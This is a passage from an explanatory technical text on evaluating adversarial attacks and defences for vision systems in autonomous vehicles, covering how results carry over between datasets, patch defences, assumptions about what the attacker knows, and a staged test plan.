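So far, the system has mostly turned out safer than its model, but it can also be less safe. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for mistakes that barely lower a perception system's score but make the car break a driving rule, such as by causing a collision.

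Researchers at the British company Five AI tested two planners in five simulated road scenes. They first deleted one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to find which deletions caused a collision. For each of these, they searched for the shortest disappearance that still caused one. They then made small random changes that restored some of the missing detections, and kept a change if the perception score rose and the car still failed. For both planners, they found errors that gave a better perception score but still made the car fail.

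A low average miss rate can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose ten vehicles are in view for 30 seconds, and the detector misses one of them for 1.5 seconds. It has missed only 0.5% of what it should have detected, but that is enough for a crash if the missed vehicle was approaching while the car turned across its path. The average gives an oncoming vehicle the same weight as a parked one, and a continuous 1.5-second gap the same weight as an equal number of missed frames scattered over the whole drive. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore also used a score that penalises the longest unbroken gap, because a tracker usually fills in brief gaps.

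They inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, so they haven't shown that anyone could cause them with a patch. They also report that the errors are isolated among the planner's possible inputs, which suggests that ordinary mistakes would seldom match them. The finding still matters for choosing scenarios, because an attacker who understands the planner may need to hide only one object at one moment.

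A system can also fail to use correct detections without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues discuss the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road. According to the official investigation, the system changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

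### Should anyone test a model on its own?

The case against testing a model in isolation is that the result overstates the present risk in some cases and understates it in others. RP2 looked effective in such tests but never made a simulated car drive past a stop line. Its transfer rate was low, yet it hid a stop sign from a commercial car every time. Testing the model alone can also rank attacks in the wrong order, as it did with SIB's hiding and appearing methods, so that engineers spend their time on the less serious problem. A manufacturer deciding whether to recall a car should not rely on a single-frame success rate.

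The argument for testing the detector separately is that the system around it may change. A weakness in the detector may do no harm today because the car stores the signs it has detected, but a later design might remove that memory, make the tracker discard undetected objects sooner, or use the same detector for a different job. One of the four commercial cars already has no such memory. If nobody had tested the detector separately, engineers who changed the surrounding system wouldn't know which weaknesses it had been making harmless.

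The attack can change too. The original stop-sign attacks caused no violations in most of the simulated cars, and an evaluator with only those results might have declared the cars safe. But the detector tests had shown that patches could hide a sign at some distances, and SysAdv exploited that weakness to cause missed stops.

Testing the model is also often the only practical way to find out why something failed. Wang and colleagues point out that commercial cars are expensive and closed to inspection, which makes it hard to trace the cause of a vulnerability or compare defences. They designed SysHA and SysAA so that researchers could estimate system-level success from tests on public models, and they say they aren't dismissing the older measures.

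Both arguments are right, but they apply to different decisions. A claim about the risk from a deployed system needs a system-level test, with attacks designed for that system. Isolated tests are more useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a repair has worked, but only if researchers report more than an average. If they publish the attack's success rate at each distance, the detector's performance on unaltered signs, and the length of each run of missed frames, an engineer can work out what the same weakness would do to a car with a different tracker, memory or braking distance, which is impossible from a single figure such as 71.2%.

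## When results from an early dataset carry over to deployment

Researchers usually start with images that are free, small and already labelled, rather than recordings from the system they care about. They move to more realistic data later, if at all. The early results help a manufacturer only if they carry over, meaning they remain true when the data change.

### What might carry over

Suppose researchers test an attack on cropped photographs of road signs. The attack fools the undefended model 90% of the time. Defence A stops more attacks than defence B, and both are better than no defence. The attack fails on small signs, and the researchers conclude that the camera can't record the pattern's fine detail. Evidence that one of these results holds for a car's camera may show little about the others, because each depends on a different similarity between the cropped photographs and the car's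 images.

| Result | What the early data and the deployment data must share |
|---|---|
| Success rate: the attack works 90% of the time | Nearly everything that affects the attack, including object sizes, light, camera, labels and the mix of easy and hard images |
| Ranking: A beats B | No difference that hurts one defence much more than the other |
| Direction: A is better than no defence | Whatever A uses to recognise or resist the attack, and a similar amount of harm to ordinary images |
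| Explanation: the attack fails because its detail is too fine | The cause itself, even if the success rates differ |

Success rates are the least likely to carry over. In the road test of commercial cars, they were far lower than in the original papers. A ranking of defences can still carry over, since the order stays the same if every defence loses 30 points. But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the defences is worth having. Defence A could beat defence B on both datasets even if both did worse on the second than no defence at all.

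The most useful result to carry over is an explanation of why an attack worked or failed, because evaluators can use it to predict what will happen under new conditions. Knowing that the patches on RAND's Jeep covered too few pixels helps an evaluator predict the effect of a different lens, while knowing the success rate at one height doesn't. However, an explanation may reflect the particular dataset rather than the attack.

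### Ten detectors and two small datasets

An early example of this danger comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), written when attacks and defences were much cruder than they are now. They examined ten methods of detecting altered images so that a model can reject them. They used MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's colour pictures, which are almost the same size (28 and 32 pixels across).

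The table shows how four of the methods did against a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector.

| Detection method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| A second neural network trained to spot altered images | Caught 98% | Caught 70%, but only by also rejecting 40% of unaltered images |
| Kernel density: checks how much the image resembles the training images, as the network represents them | Worked | Failed; 80% of altered images looked more typical than the originals |
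| Principal components: looks for unusual patterns in the pixels | Worked | Found no difference |
| Dropout: randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes | Caught 75% | Caught 95% |

Switching from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changed which defence was best. Carlini and Wagner measured how much an attacker who knew about the detector had to change an image, in L2 distance, to fool both the model and the detector. On MNIST, the average distance rose from 2.05 without a defence to 3.68 with dropout and 3.81 with kernel density, so a researcher who used only MNIST would have narrowly preferred kernel density. On CIFAR-10, kernel density was useless, while dropout raised the distance about fivefold, a larger relative increase than on MNIST.

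The principal-components method detected changes to the blank borders of MNIST images, although it had seemed to detect a general property of adversarial examples. The method describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the collection. Altered digits contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns lay mostly along the edges of the image. MNIST digits are centred on a larger blank background, so the border pixels are nearly always zero, and typical attacks made them slightly positive. An attacker could have avoided detection by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

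One discouraging result did carry over from MNIST to CIFAR-10. Against an attacker who knew about it, the second neural network increased the required distance by only about 10% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10. This is probably because an attacker who can use gradients to fool one network can search in much the same way for an image that fools two, whatever the pictures show.

### Images chosen because they survive

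The problem remains with larger photographs. JumpReLU is a defence that suppresses weak signals inside a network. Another older study, *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* by Pestana, Liu and colleagues, reports that it works well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, whose photographs cover 1,000 categories.

Their own experiment shows that two sets of photographs with the same categories can also give opposite results. They downloaded about a million pictures from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three models all labelled correctly. They then attacked these, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 15,554 kept their correct labels on all three models, and these became the "robust" set.

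The table shows the share of images on which ResNet-50, one of the three models, kept or regained its original answer under the same attack. BaRT applies a random series of changes, such as blurring and compression, to each image. ResUpNet is meant to restore the image's brightness values.

| Defence | Non-robust images | Robust images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 100% |
| BaRT | 11% | 98% |
| ResUpNet | 35% | 85% |

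Both defences help on the non-robust images, where ResUpNet is clearly better, but both do harm on the robust images, where ResUpNet does more harm. So the success rate, the ranking of the defences and whether they help or harm all change with the images, even though the model, the attack and the list of categories stay the same.

The contrast is partly circular, because the researchers chose the robust images for surviving the same attack on the same model. At twice the permitted change, both defences helped on the robust images and ResUpNet was again ahead. But VGG-16, which played no part in choosing the images, also did far better on the robust set without a defence, keeping 51% of its answers compared with 3%. Three random samples of 5,000 ordinary ImageNet images gave nearly identical results. An evaluator should therefore worry more about how someone selected the images, such as by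 keeping only large, clear, centred road signs, than about chance differences between random samples.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's rank correlation is a simple way to compare two rankings. Take every pair of defences and check whether both datasets put them in the same order. Then

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The result is 1 if the rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The invented example below gives the percentage of attacked images that each defended model reads correctly.

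| Defence | Early dataset | Deployment-like data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 30% |

A ranks above B and C on the early dataset but below them on the deployment-like data, while B ranks above C on both datasets. One pair keeps its order and two pairs reverse, so *τ* = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −1/3.

Choosing the early winner would have been a mistake here, because A reads 15 percentage points fewer images than B on the data that matter. But these figures can't show that the early dataset is generally a bad guide, because three defences have only six possible orders. If the second order were random, *τ* would be −1/3 or lower half the time, and the rankings would match perfectly one time in six.

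The scores are uncertain too. If each deployment figure came from a separate set of 100 images, the 5-point gap between B and C would have a standard error of about 6.6 points. Repeating the test could easily reverse their order, which would change *τ* to −1.

*τ* also does not show whether the defences help. If the undefended model reads 10% of the attacked images in both datasets, all three defences are useful in both. If it instead reads 25% of those in the deployment-like dataset, A is harmful in that dataset. An evaluator should always include the undefended model in the comparison.

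Defences can't be ranked against each other when each is tested on a different dataset. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists the best reported performance of several defences against patches, including 92.2% on INRIA, a set of photographs of people, and 47% on a set of small traffic lights. The gap could come from the defences, the attacks or the size of the objects.

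### Patch defences on screen and in front of a phone

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They put 94 types of patch on the same photographs of people, from INRIA and COCO, and tested defences under the same settings. The attacker knew the detector.

The table shows six of the defences against two kinds of patch. T-SEA makes patches that look like coloured noise, while GNAP uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. The scores are average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the change from having no defence in brackets.

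| Defence | Noisy patches (T-SEA) | Natural-looking patches (GNAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 73.5 |
| NAPGuard | 79.2 (+42.6) | 81.3 (+7.8) |
| PAD | 73.6 (+37.0) | 83.2 (+9.7) |
| NutNet | 68.0 (+31.5) | 80.5 (+7.0) |
| Adyolo | 56.3 (+19.7) | 75.5 (+2.0) |
| SAC | 48.8 (+12.2) | 73.5 (0.0) |
| DIFFender | 47.6 (+11.0) | 67.5 (−6.0) |

The ranking carries over very well. Of the 15 pairs of defences, only NAPGuard and PAD change places, so *τ* is about 0.87. Agreement this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With patches from DM-NAP, another natural-looking method, *τ* is 0.6. The size of the improvement doesn't carry over, however, and DIFFender helps against the noisy patches but does harm with the natural-looking ones.

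Researchers had previously attributed the defences' poor results against natural-looking patches to the patches' fine detail, which was thought to resemble the surroundings more closely than the detail in noisy patches does. Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference between the two kinds. They suggest instead that the defences did poorly because they had been trained on patches of a different style. When they retrained three defences on their more varied collection, all three improved against both kinds. That fits their explanation, but the retrained defences also had more examples to learn from, which might have helped regardless of style. Part of the apparent failure may also arise because GNAP patches do less damage to begin with, which leaves a defence less to repair, even though every defence in the table ends up with a higher score against them.

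The researchers then printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in different light and from different angles. Most defences that did well on screen also did well here. The exception was PAD, which had the second-highest average score of the nine main defences on screen but scored below many of the others in the photographs. Its masks showed that it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. An evaluator who needs to protect a sign reader can't tell from this whether PAD would also remove signs. The physical test is also small, with 540 frames for 30 patches, an average of 18 each, so it can't cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

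In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two aerial images of the same place, mark what has changed and name the land cover before and after. They used four datasets and made faint digital alterations to the images. The final maps could be badly wrong even when the models still located the changed areas fairly well, and models with quite different designs shared this weakness. But the kind of error depended on the dataset and the type of land. Some attacks hid real changes, some created false ones, and some mislabelled what had changed. A fall in the overall score would therefore be poor evidence that an attacker could hide a new building.

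### Differences that can change the result

Resolution affects even the meaning of "a small change". Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, note that each pixel carries more information in a low-resolution image. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.002% of a picture 224 pixels across, a common size for ImageNet models. The L2 limit has a similar problem. If an attacker changes each of *n* colour values by the same amount *c*, then

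L2 distance = *c* × √*n*

If one image has 49 times as many values as another, the same L2 limit, spread evenly, allows only one-seventh as much change to each value. Two papers can therefore use the same limit on images of different sizes and test very different attackers.

An object's size in pixels matters separately from the size of the image. A sign that fills a cropped photograph may be only 15 pixels wide in the car's camera image when the car has to decide whether to brake. Evaluators can shrink the early photographs to match, but they should do so after adding the patch, so that it loses detail along with the sign. Pasting a sharp patch onto an already shrunken photograph gives the attacker detail that the real camera would never record.

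The list of classes determines which errors are possible. A model that guesses at random is right 10% of the time with CIFAR-10's ten classes but 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's thousand, so the same accuracy under attack means different things on the two datasets. An untargeted attack may easily make a model mistake one dog breed for another, but that is little evidence that it could make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If the list has no class for an object the deployed system will encounter, as with RAND's Jeep, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct answer before any attack begins.

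Backgrounds can make a defence look good for the wrong reason, as MNIST's blank margins did. A defence that searches for busy texture may work well when people stand in front of plain walls but raise false alarms when they stand in front of shop signs or foliage. Testing it on unaltered pictures from the place of deployment should reveal these false alarms with little effort, because no attack is needed.

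Sensors and file formats also change the pattern. Cameras differ in noise, sharpening and how they handle bright light. JPEG compression discards fine detail and often stores colour more coarsely than brightness, and both losses can weaken a patch. Zheng and colleagues saved their images as lossless PNG files, but a surveillance camera that compresses its video before sending it to a detector might weaken some of the same attacks. Compression can also make a defence look better than it is. If evaluators paste an uncompressed patch onto a compressed photograph, a defence could learn to find the patch by its lack of compression marks, a clue that would disappear once someone printed the patch.

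Poor labels distort an attack's measured success rate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that reads every sign correctly scores only 95%. An attack that has no effect on this model appears to succeed 5% of the time if the evaluator counts every answer that differs from the label as a success. Inaccurate boxes affect small objects more. Detection tests often require the model's box and the labelled box to overlap by at least half of the area that they cover together. If the label is 5 pixels too far to the left, a perfect detection of a 75-pixel sign has an overlap of 88%, while one of a 15-pixel sign has exactly 50%, and a slightly larger labelling error would make it a miss. Because distant signs appear small, an evaluator could mistake such misses at long range for the effect of an attack.

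Overlap with training data usually makes a defence look too good. After Zheng and colleagues retrained Adyolo, it scored between 71 and 79 against five attack methods included in its training, but only 22 and 38 against two that weren't. NAPGuard scored 85 to 86 against the familiar methods and 73 and 71 against the unfamiliar ones. Both defences had also done worse against those two methods before the retraining, so overlap doesn't explain the whole gap. But someone who saw only the results for familiar methods would have thought Adyolo far safer than it was. A model may also have learned from the test photographs themselves, which is hard to rule out when they have been online for years. Using new pictures from the deployed camera avoids this problem.

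### Scenarios that the data cannot test

Some missing information makes a test impossible, not just less accurate. Still images can't show whether a tracker would lose a sign, because the evaluator doesn't know which missed frames would follow one another. An evaluator could shrink one photograph step by step to imitate approaching the sign, but every frame would have the same light, dirt and viewing angle, which could make a hiding attack look more reliable than it is.

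An evaluator needs to know the distance to the sign to tell whether an attack succeeds before or after the car has to brake. An evaluator who knows the camera can often estimate this distance from the sign's width in pixels, but not if someone has cropped and resized the image without recording how. A recording should therefore include the original frames, the time of each frame, the vehicle's speed and the camera settings.

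Several published attacks depend on these details. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe GhostStripe, which shines flickering light on a sign. Many cameras read an image one row at a time, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes. An ordinary photograph of the sign contains no record of that timing. They also describe reflective patches that do nothing by day and become visible to the camera when headlights hit them at night. Tests on a daytime dataset would give these patches a success rate of about zero, which would be correct for daytime but would not measure how well the attack works at night.

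Slow processing can rule out a defence in the same way. PAD takes about 30 seconds to process one image on the researchers' equipment, so a car at ordinary road speed would usually have passed the sign before PAD finished the first frame. PAD would have to run much faster for its high score on still images to matter in that car.

An evaluator who lacks the necessary records should mark the scenario as untested. If the report leaves it out without comment, readers may assume that the system passed.

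### Why evaluators still begin with small datasets

Researchers usually choose small datasets to save time. At 30 seconds per image, PAD would need about a month to process the 94,000 images in Zheng and colleagues' collection one at a time, but only 100 minutes for 200 of them. Small public datasets also let other researchers repeat a test exactly, which they can't do if the test depends on a manufacturer's private recordings or the sunlight on a particular afternoon.

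Early datasets such as handwritten digits are also very good for finding faults in the attack code. As the permitted change grows, an attack on an undefended model should succeed more often, and with no limit it should almost always succeed. If it doesn't, the code is probably broken. Finding this out takes minutes on digits but could take weeks on road video, where researchers might blame the failure on the lighting or the printer. Digits don't need to resemble roads for this check to work, because it tests only the code.

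Problems arise when researchers test only on the early dataset. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model during training so that a chosen trigger later causes an error. This differs from a patch attack, so the review is evidence about researchers' habits, not about patches. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. In their conclusion, the reviewers write that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences were tested on three datasets. Morshed and colleagues similarly complain of too little variety and too many toy datasets in work on one-pixel attacks.

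A defence's failure on a small dataset is often more informative than a success, but it isn't conclusive. If an attack that is also possible in deployment easily defeats a defence on simple pictures, the defence's designers should explain why harder pictures would help. They sometimes do, as with Dropout, which caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### A plan in stages

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of small datasets by checking, before each large expense, whether the results so far are likely to carry over.

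1. Use a small public dataset to test the code. Confirm that the attack gets stronger as the limits loosen and that repeated runs agree. Don't rank defences for deployment on these results.

2. Before paying for large-scale computing, collect about 200 unaltered pictures from the deployed camera and compare them with the public dataset intended for the next stage. Look at object size in pixels, classes, backgrounds, compression and labels. Run the undefended model and every defence on both sets without an attack. If a defence already damages ordinary pictures from the deployed camera, a larger attack test on public data won't rescue it.

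3. Run the main digital comparison on public data from the same field, such as road signs shrunk to the sizes that the camera will see. Use several kinds of attack and keep some of them out of the defences' training. Report each defence beside the undefended model.

4. Before recording and labelling hours of video, repeat a small part of that comparison on the pictures from the deployed camera. Write down beforehand which result has to carry over. To choose a defence, check the ranking and the direction. To estimate risk, the success rate has to match as well, and 200 independent pictures can measure a rate near 50% only to within about 7 percentage points either way. Frames from a single approach are much less informative, because they all show the same sign in the same light.

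5. Record video with times, distances and speeds, covering the conditions that the scenario names. Use it to find runs of missed frames and to test the tracker.

6. Before booking a track or printing a full set of patches, print a few and film them at two or three distances, including the distance at which the car has to act. Go ahead with the full test if the defences keep roughly the same order and still do better than no defence. If the patches fail against the undefended model too, find out why first, since a full test of the defences would show very little.

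When a check fails, the evaluator can often find the cause by making the early images resemble the deployed ones, one difference at a time. The evaluator might shrink the images and rerun the test, then compress them, then change the backgrounds. If the ranking changes when the signs shrink to 15 pixels wide, size is the likely cause, and adding small signs to the next dataset should take priority over adding more large ones.

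Testing more than one defence at the next stage also helps. In the invented example, an evaluator who kept only A, the early winner, would have spent the rest of the budget on the defence that did worst of the three on deployment-like data. Keeping the top two would have cost more at the next stage, but B would still have been in the test.

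## What data the attacker is assumed to have

When a test uses one public dataset throughout, the attacker usually trains the surrogate on the same images used to train the target. Papers often call this a black-box test, even though the attacker has all of the target's training images. The scenario should state this access as an assumption about the attacker.

The assumption that the attacker has the training data is often wrong for a commercial product. Grosse and colleagues found that the organisations they surveyed often restricted access to training data and models. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in an attempt to test the models of large technology companies. The researchers needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what the companies had used. The assumption is more reasonable if a company has trained its model on a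 public dataset and said so.

The attacker's data is easy to overlook when the attacker downloads a ready-made surrogate. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that such a model carries over what it learned from its own training data. If that data resembles the target's, the attacker benefits without ever seeing an image. They reviewed 164 attacks and sorted them partly by how much data the attacker has and how closely it matches the target's. Among attackers who can't query the target, researchers have most often studied those whose data, or whose surrogate's data, matches the target's. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data from a different source, although they think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect thousands of roughly similar pictures from the internet.

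An attacker with "different data" may have other pictures from the same collection, pictures of the same categories from another source, or pictures of something else. An attack that works with the first kind of data may not work with the others.

### Data, architecture and parameters

An attacker can know a model's training data, its architecture or its parameters. The architecture is the network's design, such as the number of layers and how they connect. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

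An attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters has a working copy and can compute an attack on it directly, without the training data. An attacker who has the architecture and the training data can train a close imitation, but not an exact copy, because training normally starts from random parameter values. An attacker who has only the data has to guess the architecture, while one who has only the architecture has to collect and label their own images.

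It is unclear how much the attacker's data should matter. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that attacks can transfer even between models trained on different datasets. It describes the reasons for transfer as unknown, but cites a suggestion that the weakness lies in the dataset. On this view, models learn patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can disrupt. Two models trained on similar pictures would then share weaknesses even if their designs differed. To measure how much less effective an attacker is with the wrong data, researchers have to vary only the data.

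### RAND's five attackers

Zhang and colleagues, the RAND researchers who filmed the Jeep, ran a small experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10. They trained a simple image classifier that labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly, then gave five imaginary attackers different amounts of information about it. An attacker without the parameters had to train a surrogate, and one who didn't know the architecture always guessed it wrong.

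All five attackers applied the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradients to move every pixel value up or down by the same small amount to increase the model's error. For each attacker, the researchers altered 10,000 pictures that were not in the classifier's training data and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

| Parameters | Training data | Architecture | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
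|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Known | 65 points | 8% |
| Unknown | Known | Known | 63 points | 10% |
| Unknown | Known | Unknown | 57 points | 16% |
| Unknown | Unknown | Known | 58 points | 15% |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 55 points | 18% |

Losing the training data weakened the attack by 5 points when the attacker knew the architecture (63 to 58) and by 2 when they didn't (57 to 55). Losing the architecture weakened it slightly more, by 6 points with the data and 3 without. Losing both weakened it by 8 points, less than the sum of the two separate effects (11). An evaluator who tested only the two extremes would see the 8-point gap but wouldn't know whether the missing data or the missing architecture caused it.

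The researchers then repeated the last attack after heavily blurring the surrogate's training images, to imitate an attacker with a different camera or resolution. The blurring weakened the attack slightly, raising the classifier's accuracy from 18% to 20%.

These differences are too small to show which secret matters most. With 10,000 images, each figure has a standard error from sampling of only about 0.4 points. But retraining the same network with a different random seed can also change the result, and Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for each attacker. The 1-point difference between knowing the data and knowing the architecture could easily reverse in another run.

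The "ignorant" attackers also knew more than that label implies. The data that an attacker "generated" seems to have come from CIFAR-10 too, so it had the same ten categories and the same tiny pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so alike that the attacker could train a model very similar to the target. The wrong architecture was also close to the target's. They describe it as having 32 hidden layers instead of 64, but according to a note the network had three layers, so the numbers probably refer to the layers' width.

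The experiment shows that an attacker can do serious damage without the target's exact data, design or parameters, but not how much a car manufacturer gains by keeping its recordings private. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary by case, and recommend that the American military run similar tests on the models it uses. They also advise it to prioritise protecting parameters and training data, but their accuracy figures hardly support this, since hiding the architecture helped at least as much. A better reason to protect the data is that an attacker without it has to spend time and money collecting and labelling their own.

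### Three kinds of mismatch

Alecci and colleagues built a larger test called DUMB, for Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance (the share of each category in the training images). The attacker's surrogate can match or differ from the target in each respect, which gives eight cases. A real attacker usually won't know which case they are in.

The researchers chose three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each, they collected one set of 10,000 pictures through Bing and another through Google. They trained three architectures on each set at four levels of balance, from equal numbers to a 20/80 split, which made 24 models per task. They then used each model as the surrogate for attacks on all 24. They ran about 13,000 tests, including tests of simple changes to the pictures, such as blurring them or adding a black square.

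The computed attacks depended most on architecture, working much better when the surrogate and the target shared one and almost failing otherwise. The simple changes, which need no surrogate, beat the computed attacks in about a quarter of comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed.

In the men-and-women task, with the attack that transferred best, a target model trained on four times as many women as men was easy to fool with altered pictures of men, whatever the class balance of the attacker's own data. It was much harder to fool with pictures of women. So the attacker benefited from the defender's imbalance without having to match it. If the same is true of road signs, the types that are rare in the target's training data may be the easiest to attack.

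Alecci and colleagues' evidence on data sources is weaker than they suggest. They compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the other direction, and found some differences. But in both directions the surrogate and target were trained on data from different sources, so the comparison doesn't show how much an attacker gains from having data from the target's source.

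### What changes when only the data differs

Some of the same researchers extended the test to defended models. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, kept the three tasks and 13 attacks but trained the targets in ten ways. One was ordinary training, and the other nine added altered pictures to the training set. This gave 240 target models for each task and, by the paper's own formulas, 129,600 evaluations, which the paper rounds up to "over 130,000". They measured the benefit of each defence as

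attack mitigation rate = (success rate before defence − success rate after) ÷ success rate before

A rate of 100% means the defence stopped every attack that used to work, and a negative rate means it made the model easier to attack.

The best methods overall strengthened the attacks as training went on. One of them, adaptive training, reached a mitigation rate of 96.69% in one group of the bicycle tests. But 20.53% of all assessments gave a negative rate. Nearly three-quarters of these negative rates involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. For such attacks, a small change in success rate can have a large effect on the mitigation rate. A rise from 2% to 3%, for example, gives a mitigation rate of −50%.

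Marchiori and colleagues say that failures were most common when both the architecture and the balance differed. But their percentages are shares of all failures, and those cases also contain the most tests, because there are more ways for the architecture and balance to differ than to match. One can correct for this by adding up the cases for each factor and comparing their share of failures with their share of tests.

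| What differs between attacker and target | Share of tests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset source | 50% | 48% |
| Architecture | 67% | 81% |
| Class balance | 75% | 76% |

If a factor has no effect, its two percentages should be about equal. By this measure, the dataset source and the balance made almost no difference to how often a defence backfired. A different architecture made it a little more than twice as likely. (This assumes that every pairing of a surrogate with a target counts equally.)

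The attacker's data affected how much the defences helped in the hardest task, telling men from women. Against attacks that had worked at least 40% of the time, the defences helped considerably less when the attacker's data came from the other search engine. The effect was less clear in the other two tasks. The defences may have helped less because the defended models had been trained on attacks made from their own dataset.

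Both findings come from tests with only a mild mismatch between the two datasets. Bing and Google often return similar photographs of cats, and the researchers describe removing duplicates within each dataset but not between the two. They also cleaned and resized all the pictures in the same way. A manufacturer's recordings could differ far more from anything an attacker can download, so these tests can't show that the attacker's data is unimportant.

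Later studies that use the DUMB cases don't always vary the same thing. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five programs that judge whether a picture of a face is fake. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had the target program itself, and 89.8% when the attacker had a different one. In the "cross-dataset" tests, these rates fell to 65.1% and 66.7%. But every program, including the attacker's, had still been trained on FaceForensics++, and only the pictures under attack came from elsewhere. The drop therefore shows the effect of different test pictures, not of an attacker who lacks the defender's data.

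### Should evaluators always assume full knowledge?

Many researchers would avoid these complications by assuming the attacker has full knowledge. They argue that secrets leak and that a system that withstands this attacker should also withstand a weaker one.

Secrets can leak, for example when an employee takes a copy of the model or when a supplier has trained it on a public dataset without telling anyone. Cryptographers plan for leaks by designing ciphers that stay secure when everything except the key is public. A leaked model is harder to replace than a leaked key, though, because the company has to train another.

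Zhang and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent to changing the key, which is replacing a stolen model with a spare. The defender splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on each, and deploys one. If it is stolen and replaced, the thief has to attack a model whose parameters they don't know. But each model learns from only a third of the data. When attacked by someone with no inside knowledge, these models were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

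This can be turned into a rough break-even calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker has stolen the parameters. The single model is right 8% of the time if they have and 18% if they haven't, so under attack its expected accuracy is

8*q* + 18(1 − *q*) = 18 − 10*q*

If the defender always notices a theft in time, the spares improve accuracy only when *q* is above 60% (if they score 12%) or 80% (if they score 10%). An evaluator who assumed that every attacker had full knowledge would recommend the spares, because 10% to 12% is better than 8%, but that would be bad advice for most defenders.

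Defending against attackers who don't exist can also harm ordinary performance. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every picture in a secret way before giving it to the model. This made attacks much less effective at every level of attacker knowledge but lowered ordinary accuracy by 20%. Under the break-even rule from Raff and colleagues, at least 20% of all inputs would have to be attacks for this defense to be worthwhile, even if it made attacks completely ineffective. (If the 20% means percentage points, the threshold is about 27%.) The threshold would be lower if errors under attack were considered more harmful than other errors.

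Whether full knowledge gives a conservative result also depends on how well the attacker uses it. In the deepfake tests, an attacker who had the target program but used the fast gradient sign method succeeded 71.7% of the time, while an attacker with the wrong program and a stronger method succeeded 89.8% of the time. A white-box test with a weak attack can therefore make a system look safer than it is against an attacker who knows less but uses a stronger method.

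A test may also give the attacker less knowledge than its label implies. Marchiori and colleagues call the case in which all three factors match "pure white-box", but they developed the attacks on models with ordinary training, even when the target had a defence. Those attackers didn't have the defended model's parameters and couldn't adapt to the defence. Serrano and colleagues also developed their attacks this way. Their most varied training reduced average attack success in the supposedly white-box case from 85.7% to 5.2%. This would be a remarkable result against an attacker who had the defended model, but these tests don't include such an attacker.

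The full-knowledge test is still worth running because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a secret will leak over a car's lifetime, but it is a mistake to use that one result for every decision.

### Reporting several levels

Reporting results for several levels of attacker knowledge shows readers both the worst case and the more likely one. In RAND's experiment, the classifier was right 8% of the time against the best-informed attacker and 18% against the least informed. Secrecy therefore improved accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and the classifier was nearly useless under attack either way. Its owner should improve the model before spending much on keeping it secret.

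If a sign reader is right 10% of the time against an attacker who has its parameters but 85% of the time against one limited to public data, it may be acceptable today, but its safety depends heavily on keeping those parameters secret. With a gap this large, the manufacturer should protect the model carefully and have a replacement ready. Most of the attacks on the commercial cars failed without inside knowledge, so their makers may be in this position, but outsiders can't measure how the cars would perform against an attacker who has the parameters.

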